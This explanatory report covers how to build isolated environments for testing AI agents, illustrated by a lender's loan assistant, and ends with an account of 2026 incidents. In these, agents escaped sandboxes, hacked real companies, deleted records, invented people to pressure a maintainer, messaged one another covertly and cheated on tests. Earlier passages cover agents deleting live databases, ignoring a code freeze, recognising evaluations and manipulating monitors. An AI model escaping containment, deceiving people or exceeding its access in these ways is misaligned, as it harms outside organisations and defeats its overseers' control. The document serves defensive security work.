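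PocketOS had a test environment. Jacobs reports that the agent tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting storage that it treated as part of that environment. Its permissions also reached the live system, and the backups were on the same storage as the live data. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it took a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only some of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). A separate test environment is therefore not enough if the agent's account can also reach production.

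### What releasing first could cost

The lender can estimate what it would lose by releasing the capability first and finding the faults later:

expected loss = error rate × actions before detection × loss per action

Suppose that the assistant may pay out whole loans, which average €8,000, and that it wrongly pays 0.2% of them. Scattered bad loans look like good ones until the borrowers miss an instalment, so suppose that the lender makes 5,000 payments before anyone notices. If it recovers nothing from the bad ones, the expected loss is

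0.002 × 5,000 × €8,000 = €80,000

or ten bad loans. The head of lending may find this acceptable. If an officer's review costs €20 per loan, leaving it out saves €100,000 over the same 5,000 loans, and the lender comes out €20,000 ahead. The loss is also fairly predictable. If the errors are independent of one another, there is a 97% chance of 16 bad loans or fewer, which would cost at most €128,000.

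But the 0.2% applies to ordinary applications. Suppose somebody discovers a planted text that works every time and shares it with friends, who submit 200 applications over a three-day weekend. The lender would lose 200 × €8,000, or €1.6 million, however well the assistant had handled everyone else's applications.

If there is a 5% chance of such an attack before anyone notices the flaw, the expected loss rises by another 0.05 × €1.6 million, or €80,000, to €160,000. This is now more than the lender saves on reviews. Expected loss also doesn't reflect how different the two risks are. The lender can cover ten scattered bad loans by charging slightly more interest, but a small lender might not survive a loss of €1.6 million.

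An attacker can make the other two factors worse. Fraudsters will ask for the largest loan on offer, not an average one. Attackers may also delay detection. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because the agent's own account made the payments. Faster detection doesn't always help. At PocketOS, a single action did all the damage before anyone could have noticed it.

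The €500 limit reduces the expected loss from scattered errors to €5,000, but the weekend attack would still cost €100,000, twice the lender's threshold for a critical loss. The lender therefore also needs to limit the assistant's total payments. A limit of €10,000 a day would cap the loss from the same attack at €30,000. Testers who found the planted text in an isolated environment could use it 200 times without costing the lender anything, but they might not find it.

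### What isolated tests miss

There is a good case for testing on the live system. ASD's ACSC concedes that many current evaluations of agent security "only partially capture real-world deployment conditions" and can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The lender's simulated payment service might confirm every order immediately, while the real one might accept an order and then fail to confirm it, which could lead the assistant to pay out the loan twice. Invented applications can include only the problems their writers have thought of, but real applicants photograph their payslips in bad light, upload the same page three times and apply again under a married name.

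ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. An assistant that encounters only invented names and a bank that never moves money may have enough clues to recognize the test and change its behavior. If it does, a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence that the assistant will be safe after release.

Isolation takes time and money too. Someone has to build the copy and update it whenever the live system changes. Honest applicants also wait longer for their loans than they would if the assistant could pay them. After Replit separated its databases, one user in a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, called the arrangement "a little annoying", and others suggested ways to undo it. A few forum posts don't prove much, but an organisation that makes isolation too inconvenient should expect its staff to look for ways round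 it.

The lender could instead release the capability to 50 real applicants, with an officer watching and a switch to turn it off. This would probably reveal the double payments and the unreadable payslips within days. European law requires some financial firms to let testers attack their live systems.

However, a group of 50 is too small to reveal rare faults. If the assistant wrongly pays 0.2% of loans, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing a wrongful payment among 50. If all 50 go well, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. The group may also include no fraudsters, in which case the trial provides almost no evidence about attacks.

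Being able to roll back quickly can also give false reassurance, because restoring last week's version of the assistant prevents further wrongful payments but doesn't recover money already paid out.

### When each approach is better

The choice depends mostly on whether the lender can undo the effects of a mistake and who would suffer from them.

| | The lender bears the harm | Outsiders bear the harm |
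|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Test live with a small group. Example: a new order for the loan officers' queue | Run a short isolated test, then a small live trial with people who know about it. Example: standard reminders about missing documents |
| Hard to undo | Test in isolation, then go live with a limit on total losses. Example: payments of up to €500 | Test in isolation, then have a person approve each action. Example: letters that refuse a loan |

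A system's owner will be tempted to put too many actions in the top row. Even a reminder can cause harm, because one sent to the wrong address reveals to a stranger that somebody has applied for a loan. A payment can also belong in the right-hand column. If the assistant pays out a loan taken out in someone else's name, the lender may pursue that person for the debt before it discovers the fraud.

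The actions in the lender's proposal fall in different cells of the table, so the lender shouldn't release them together just because they arrived in one software update. It could soon test small payments with real applicants, but have an officer keep handling the refusal letters for much longer.

For actions that are hard to undo, the lender will usually need both kinds of test, starting with the isolated one. The red team can look for attacks in isolation without anyone losing money, and a small live trial can then reveal what the simulation got wrong. The lender can also use shadow mode, running the assistant on real applications and recording its actions without carrying them out. That would reveal the unreadable payslips but not the double payment, because no order would reach the real payment service.

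### The advice of five countries' cyber agencies

In their guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners also treat isolation as a first step. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. CISA and the US National Security Agency wrote it with the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies advise organisations to adopt agents incrementally, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. An organisation should try an agent in a sandbox before production, then widen its access and autonomy in phases, and reduce them if something goes wrong. People should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and the agent should not decide which actions those are. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk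 containment over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since a simpler tool might do it or the organisation might be able to stop doing it.

In one sentence, the agencies go further and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They probably mean that low-risk tasks should be the default for now and that anyone who uses agents for riskier tasks needs much stronger controls, since the same document explains at length how to control agents that take high-impact actions. Taken literally, the sentence would rule out even the lender's present assistant, because it reads credit records. The agencies leave each organisation to decide what counts as low-risk, though they recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

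The guidance isn't legally binding, and it doesn't cite any comparison between organisations that adopted agents gradually and those that did so all at once. Still, the lender loses little by starting small. It could keep the payments in the isolated copy for now and first let the assistant remind applicants about missing documents. Even then, the assistant should only choose from standard letters and send them to the address already on file, so that a doctored payslip can't make it leak information.

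## How is an isolated test environment built?

An isolated environment needs a barrier in every area where the system could do damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) identifies five such areas in advice it published in August 2026. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists them as where the code runs, the agent's network connections, its privileges on its own machine, its accounts and credentials, and the data it can access. A gap in one area can make the other barriers useless. For example, the coding agent at PocketOS already had permissions that reached the live system, so it didn't have to break out of anything.

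### Separate computing

The lender rents a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The rest of the assistant, which reads documents and calls tools, runs on the lender's own machines, so the lender can isolate that part.

| Compartment | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The program has its own files and processes but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system | Accidental changes to other programs and files | Flaws in the shared kernel, and settings that expose the host's files |
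| Container with stronger kernel isolation | Extra software handles most of the program's requests before they reach the host's kernel | Many attacks on kernel flaws | Flaws in the extra software, which also slows some programs down |
| Virtual machine | Software called a hypervisor imitates a whole computer with its own kernel | Direct attacks on the host's kernel | Flaws in the hypervisor, and any folder shared with the host |
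| Dedicated hardware | The agent has a physical computer to itself | Attacks on other work through a shared machine | Everything the computer can reach over the network |

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that NCSC proposes a similar set of isolation levels, from running an agent alongside other software without isolation to running it on dedicated hardware.

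A virtual machine is safer than a container for testing the lender's assistant, and it costs only slightly more. The assistant can't write or run programs, but testers will upload malicious documents, and the software that opens them may have flaws, like the outdated video tool that Microsoft's red team found. An agent that runs its own code needs at least a virtual machine.

Careless settings can undo any of these forms of isolation. A virtual machine that shares a folder of customer files with its host is worse than a well-configured container. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". NCSC recommends several layers of isolation for the same reason. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it also advises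 separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model where possible. The lender should therefore keep the logs and the stop control on a different computer from the assistant's virtual machine, in case the assistant escapes.

### The network and the services on the list

A virtual machine with an open internet connection is not an isolated environment. After an incident in one of its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

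The safer default is to block every connection and then permit the few that the test needs. Heaton describes NCSC's four levels of restriction:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. The agent can reach only the destinations on an approved list.
3. The agent can reach only the service that runs the model.
4. The agent can reach nothing outside, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The lender can't reach level 4 because its supplier doesn't provide copies of the model. It can reach level 3 if it puts every simulated service inside the environment. Turner explains that when an agent needs wider access, a proxy (a program that relays the agent's traffic) can hold unusual connections until a person approves them. This works for a few requests a day, but a tester who has to approve two hundred will probably stop reading them.

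Giving the agent read-only internet access doesn't help much. Heaton points out that an agent can leak private data in the URL of a page it requests. Requesting a page can also confirm something or trigger a password reset.

Even a short list of permitted destinations needs care, because it controls which services the agent can contact but not what those services do next. EchoLeak could get data out through an approved Microsoft service, so any permitted service is part of the environment's boundary.

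The lender's list has one entry, the model supplier. If the supplier's service can also search the web for the model and the lender leaves that feature on, the assistant can reach almost any website through its single permitted destination, and the lender's firewall will record only ordinary traffic to the supplier. Other services have the same weakness. A server that supplies software packages may download whatever the agent requests, which a fixed set of packages would prevent. Shared storage may let one agent leave messages for another, or for its own next run. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents to the intended channels and looking for places where an agent could leave something that remains after the run.

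So the lender should check whether each permitted service can fetch, forward, store or run anything at the agent's request, and switch off any of these functions the test doesn't need. It should also check whether the service would keep working after the agent stops. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a concern from a workshop with more than 400 participants that agents can act through several tools and connected services, so cutting off one computer may not stop them.

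### Simulated tools, invented data and test credentials

A simulated tool accepts the same requests as the real one and gives the same kinds of reply, but has no effect outside the environment. Besides the payment simulator, the lender needs an email simulator that saves each letter in a folder for the testers.

To keep the payment simulator from confirming every order, the lender can collect a year of error messages from its real payment service and have the simulator return them at about the same rate, along with some delays and lost confirmations.

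If the environment keeps the real email service, the assistant could copy an address from a doctored payslip and send a letter to a stranger, even if the testers use only test addresses.

Invented records protect applicants because a leak reveals nothing about anyone. Real records with the names removed are a poor substitute, since a salary, postcode and employer together may identify somebody. An invented applicant could still match a real person by accident, but the lender can avoid most of the harm by using email domains reserved for examples and account numbers its bank has set aside for testing.

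Some invented records can serve as alarms. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies suggest placing "canaries" in a test environment to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. The lender could add a credit record that no application refers to. If the record is opened, the assistant has looked where it had no reason to, even if nothing from the record appears in a letter. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that NCSC recommends similar decoys on live systems to give early warning of automated attackers. A decoy can't detect an agent that never touches it, though, so the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that an agent stayed within bounds.

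The assistant also needs credentials, such as keys for the payment simulator. NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, with the fewest permissions and the shortest lifetime that the task allows. A short lifetime mainly limits the damage from a stolen key. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, half of its lifetime remains on average, which is half an hour for a one-hour key and six months for a one-year key. But an agent can easily do damage within half an hour using a key it already holds. To prevent an accident like the one at PocketOS, the lender has to make sure that test keys don't work on production systems at all.

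A proxy can also add the key to each request after the request leaves the agent, as Turner describes. The agent never has the key, so it cannot leak it, but it can still misuse any access the proxy allows.

### Why instructions and safeguards are not isolation

Telling the assistant "you are in a test, so never contact the real bank" is useful because it prevents some accidental mistakes and gives testers a standard for judging what the assistant did. NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to state the task, its limits and any rules of engagement.

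An instruction doesn't prevent an agent from taking an action. Planted text can override it, and the agent at Replit broke the code freeze without any attacker's help. NCSC warns that agents may take instructions literally or interpret them in unexpected ways. It also warns that important constraints can be lost during long tasks. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software may compress the earlier part of a session and drop a constraint. NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them.

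Suppose the assistant obeys the rule about the bank 99.9% of the time. If the lender's 2,000 attempts involve 10,000 tool calls, each a chance to break the rule, the assistant will break it about ten times.

The model's own safeguards aren't a barrier either, since attackers can bypass them and testers may need to turn them off. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards.

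A barrier counts as isolation only if it would hold even when the model produces the worst possible request. Firewalls and virtual machines are also software and sometimes fail, but a firewall rule applies no matter what the model has been prompted to do. An engineer can check in a minute whether the environment can reach the bank, whereas no finite number of tests can show that a model will always follow its instructions.

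### Monitoring, stopping and resetting

Monitoring lets testers detect when another layer has failed. NCSC recommends recording the agent's transcripts and actions, as well as the environment's access logs, proxy activity and network traffic, so that operators can analyse them during and after the test. The agent must not be able to edit these records, which may be the only good evidence of what happened if testers are unable to reproduce it.

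A person or an AI system also has to read the logs during the run. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he attributed this to the volume of data. An AI monitor can be useful, but it reads text that the agent has written, so the agent may be able to manipulate it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies advise treating that text as if it could contain an attack on the monitor.

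The lender's environment is small enough for fixed rules to do most of the monitoring. The run pauses if the assistant tries an address that isn't on the list, opens the decoy record or orders more than €10,000 in a day. These rules don't interpret the applicant's documents, so planted text can't suppress an alarm. They will miss anything subtler, such as a misleading letter, so people still have to read a sample.

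A stop control is useful only if it works without the agent's cooperation. It should run on a different machine from the agent, under an account the agent can't use. NCSC says stopping the agent's program may not be enough, and that operators should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. The lender also has to clear the payment simulator's queue, or orders the assistant has already placed will still go through.

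Staffing matters as much as the switch. In comments published by Professional Security, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx asks who will pull the plug at two in the morning. The lender needs an answer because it plans to run thousands of automated attacks overnight. NCSC suggests keeping early experiments to office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The lender would first run the attack program for a day or two with someone watching. After that, it can rely on the fixed rules to stop the run at night. Any monitoring failure should also stop the run.

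After each run, the lender should destroy the environment and build a new one from a saved, verified copy. Cleaning up by hand may leave behind a planted document or a note in the assistant's memory, which would affect the next result. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. A rebuild doesn't erase anything stored elsewhere, such as conversation histories on the supplier's computers, and it restores any mistake in the saved copy. Because a rebuild can also destroy evidence, the lender should copy the logs to another machine before every reset. If something unexpected has happened, the lender should disconnect the environment and keep it for investigation.

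### Three official texts

Between August and November 2026, cyber agencies in three countries published advice on containing agents, after several AI companies said that models had left their test environments and attacked real organisations.

| | Date and status | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| UK: NCSC's interim advice | 20 August; formal guidance will replace it | Designers and operators of environments for agents with significant autonomy, in organisations of any size |
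| US: key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | 16 October; voluntary | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision; some practices may suit deployers |
| Australia: *Securing AI testing environments* | 12 November; guidance | Mainly senior leaders responsible for testing what AI can do in cyber security |

ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* notes the UK advice covers small firms and public bodies as well as large companies. The US practices refer to "super intelligence", which Johnson calls the government's preferred term. CISA says the practices are particularly for unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. The Australian guidance concentrates on tests where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have weakened its safeguards, and it doesn't cover production. The lender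 therefore fits the UK audience best, though it can draw on all three sets of guidance.

The agencies agree that organisations should consider before a run what could go wrong, give the agent only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, and be able to stop it quickly. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be, because the agencies don't work independently. NCSC, NSA, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre co-wrote the May 2026 guidance on agents discussed in the previous section.

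The biggest difference for the lender is what counts as a failure. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker directed the action through prompt injection, they treat it as instructed, so the primary cause is the injection and not a control incident. This definition suits an AI company that wants to know whether its model departs from its task unprompted. But if the lender used it for its incident log, the log would leave out the doctored bank statement, the attack the lender fears most. NCSC's approach is broader and includes unintended actions that arise from an agent's instructions, its tools or the systems it can access.

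NCSC's levels let an organisation see how isolated its agent is and what the next improvement would be. NCSC also wants an agent's outside traffic to be easy to trace to its operator, so that outsiders who notice a problem know whom to contact. The US practices give the most detail on what to do after a failure. Before resuming, operators are expected to check whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The Australian Signals Directorate's key actions include testing the emergency shutdown and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

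### The lender's environment

The lender should keep real whatever it wants to learn about and simulate whatever could cause harm.

| Part | In the test environment |
|---|---|
| Model | Real, in the version the lender plans to release, through a separate account with web search and code execution off |
| System prompt, filters and payment limits | Real copies, so that testers attack what applicants would meet |
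| Assistant's software and upload page | Real copies in a virtual machine, open only to testers |
| Memory | Real software, empty at the start of each run |
| Applicants and documents | Invented |
| Credit records | Simulated database with invented records and one decoy |
| Payments | Simulator that records orders and sometimes fails |
| Letters | Simulator that saves each letter and sends nothing |
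| Loan officers | Real officers with a test queue, for payments above €500 |

The separate account also protects the live assistant. A supplier that sees hundreds of attacks from one customer may suspend the account, and if the live assistant shared it, real applications would stop too. The lender should get the supplier's written agreement before testing starts. It should also set a spending limit on the new account, because a program that runs all night can produce a large bill even if it stays isolated.

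Before any agent runs, an engineer who didn't build the environment should make these checks:

1. From inside the virtual machine, try to reach the real bank, the credit bureau, the live database and an ordinary website. Every attempt must fail and appear in the log.
2. With the live system's owner present, try each test credential on production. None may work.
3. Ask the model to open a web page that the lender controls. The page must receive no visit.
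4. Compare the invented applicants with the customer list. There must be no matches.
5. Order a payment and a letter. Both must appear in the simulators, and nothing may reach the bank or the post.
6. Open the decoy record. The alarm must go off and the run must pause within a minute.
7. Use the stop control during a batch of payments. The assistant, its connection to the model and any waiting orders must all stop within ten seconds.
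8. Switch off the monitoring. The run must stop by itself.
9. Leave a file and a note in the assistant's memory, then reset. Both must be gone, and the logs must still exist elsewhere.
10. Send an honest application through the whole process. It must succeed, or later failures to commit fraud will mean nothing.

The US agencies ask for several similar checks of the monitors, logs, network lists and shutdown mechanisms before agents restart after an incident, but there's no good reason to wait for an incident. If a check fails, the lender should postpone the run. It should also repeat the first three checks whenever someone changes the network, the credentials or the supplier's settings.

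Passing all ten shows that the barriers stop what one engineer tried. A determined attacker might find something else, so a human tester should spend a day trying to get out. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with AI systems too, but only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. The human should go first, because the lender would need a reliable sandbox before letting an agent attack it.

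### What it costs, and what a small firm can leave out

Suppose the lender's environment takes 20 working days to build and one day a month to maintain, at €600 a day. The first year costs €19,200. In the previous section, releasing full-size payments without this testing had an expected loss of €160,000, so the environment would pay for itself if it prevented 12% of that loss.

If the lender releases only payments of up to €500, with a total of €10,000 a day, the expected loss from scattered errors falls to €5,000, and a 5% chance of a €30,000 weekend attack adds €1,500. The total of €6,500 is less than the €19,200 the environment costs, so it can't pay for itself. The lender would still have good reasons to build it, because leaked records and wrongful refusals harm applicants and the lender will probably want to raise the limit later. But a firm with only small, reversible risks might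 reasonably build much less.

A wholesaler with twelve employees might want a commercial assistant to answer customers' emails about their orders, with all the supplier's safeguards on. The assistant runs entirely on the supplier's computers, so the firm has nothing to put in a virtual machine. The firm also doesn't need dedicated hardware, a local model, decoy records or attacks on its own monitoring. Those measures make more sense for organisations that test agents with weakened safeguards or the ability to run code.

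The wholesaler still needs a separate test mailbox, a couple of dozen invented customers, and a rule on its mail server that delivers the assistant's messages only to the firm's own test addresses. The assistant's test account must not be able to open the real mailbox or the order system. Somebody should also practise turning the assistant off, because changing a password doesn't always end an open session. This might take a day or two.

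The supplier controls the rest of the boundary, so the firm has to ask about it. Heaton suggests asking which of the four network levels the agent runs at, whose identity it uses, what the supplier logs, whether the customer can see those logs, and how to switch the agent off. If the supplier can't answer, the firm has a reason to choose another product or limit the assistant to drafting.

Accounts differ on whether NCSC's advice is less strict for small firms. Infosecurity Magazine says NCSC recommends a robust sandbox for higher-risk deployments, but Professional Security and Turner both report that NCSC wants agents always to run in one. The accounts are compatible if a sandbox can be as simple as the wholesaler's. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that NCSC told organisations in earlier advice, from May 2026, to start small and plan for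 failure.

The wholesaler's savings depend on what the assistant can do. If it can later issue refunds, the firm will also need a payment simulator, because the mail rule that was enough for badly worded replies won't stop refunds from leaving its bank account.

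## What happened when test environments failed in 2026?

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta each disclosed that AI models under test had acted against real organisations. The guidance in the previous section came after these disclosures. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, OpenAI's agents found a way out of a sealed environment, and Anthropic's and Meta's tests were connected to the internet by accident.

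| Kind of failure | Cause | Worst known consequence | How it came to light | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access left open on purpose (AISI) | Testers allowed internet access and had no live monitoring of the test | An attempt to put malicious code into public software, which a person refused | Security alert three days after the first action | Justify each internet connection and monitor runs live |
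| A barrier that gave way (OpenAI) | Unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox was allowed to use | A break-in at another company, Hugging Face | Security alert about eight weeks after agents first got online | Remove the internet connection |
| A mistaken configuration (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) | Nobody knew that the test machines were online | Break-ins at several companies, with stolen credentials and deleted records | At Anthropic, a search of old records up to seven months later | Check the isolation before every run |

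### Access left open on purpose

To compare two simulated networks, AISI had seven models try to break into them in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most that each model could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

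Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

These rates are a poor guide to which model is safest. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. One agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort. The five models with clean records had only about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of 28%.

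In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, so it did no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the first unsanctioned action had taken place three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

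AISI gives four explanations:

- The agents were persistent, and deceiving people was one of the routes they found to their goal.
- The task was hard, and faulty prompts in some runs suggested that it had no solution within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.
- Internet access was open and monitoring was weak. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider it soon enough.
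- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI had thought that the models' training made this unnecessary.

The third explanation is the most uncomfortable for AISI. On 21 July, four days before the first action, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but the finding was a reason to recheck what the agents could reach.

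In August AISI promised tighter network controls for these tests, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. It also promised to make testers justify internet access, which had previously been the default. On 1 October AISI reported on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and on the work that remained. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The title refers to "alignment failures", meaning that the model's conduct was at fault as well as the set-up.

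### A barrier that gave way

OpenAI's agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The sandbox could contact an internal service for software packages, and that service had its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to get online and to leave messages for one another. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

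Some of the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

The tasks themselves contributed to the failure. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read the published version of the test, which also checks how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing on the test by attacking Hugging Face.

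OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the package service and restarted the tests, and agents soon found another way through. The decisive alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

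OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. At the time, the company was already using such monitors elsewhere, but not on these tests. Its estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the system.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI first paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. OpenAI then set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule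 is easy to copy, and it would have helped in May, when people saw the warning signs but the runs continued.

In September another agent escaped its environment. According to Business Standard, it reached an outside chatbot during training, even though the environment was supposed to have no internet access. This did far less harm than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it happened after two months of work on containment. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models.

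### OpenAI's decision to train offline

OpenAI resumed that training on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can browse without accessing a real site. Agents still have browsers and can write code, but they may communicate only with authorised agents.

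After July, OpenAI cut most of the connections through which a model in its test environment might get online, but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses in what remained. Business Standard quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. Engadget reports that the agents also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them.

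OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power on this search and doesn't say how many services the search covered, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary agent would have found the same flaws. But these were the connections left after a deliberate effort to remove others, at a company that had just had a serious incident. Security teams also tend to approve logging and authentication services without much thought.

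A model trained offline may handle live websites less well, because stored pages don't change when an agent fills in a form. OpenAI thinks that neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet. It presents the policy as temporary, until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said which safeguards would be enough.

### A mistaken configuration

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them, its model Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in total. A fourth incident, from January, was found in August in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

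All four incidents happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company, copied user data and deleted records. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran before the package was taken down about an hour later.

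Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not directly comparable with AISI's 10 in 122. AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which it thought Claude could have got online, and many of those may never have had a working connection. Anthropic's much lower rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude attacks real systems once it can reach them.

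Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its search began, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude had been told that nothing was real and had behaved accordingly. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) largely withdrew this explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue with the task.

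Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it was unauthorised to do so. An internal research model had stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic first reported as an encouraging sign, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran it.

People outside the companies disagree about what to blame. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute tells Scientific American. She worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks it is significant that models from several companies took routes their operators hadn't authorised, even though the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars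 to prevent this. Both can be right, because closing the network connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents regardless of how the models reasoned, but once it was open, the models' conduct determined how much damage followed.

Newer models aren't reliably safer. In a simulation of the malicious-package incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

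Irregular's mistake also affected Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models got online during an Irregular test and compromised a website with the same name as the invented target. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a similar break-in by Meta's Muse Spark model. Meta has published little else. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who says the model also changed the victim's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions the company's monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Engadget also names Google among the companies with reports of AI misbehaviour, but doesn't say what happened, so the case can't be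 assigned to any of the three kinds.

Irregular told The Record that the cases at the three companies were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but wouldn't say whether other clients had been affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular's own report, published later in August, didn't give a total for the incidents.

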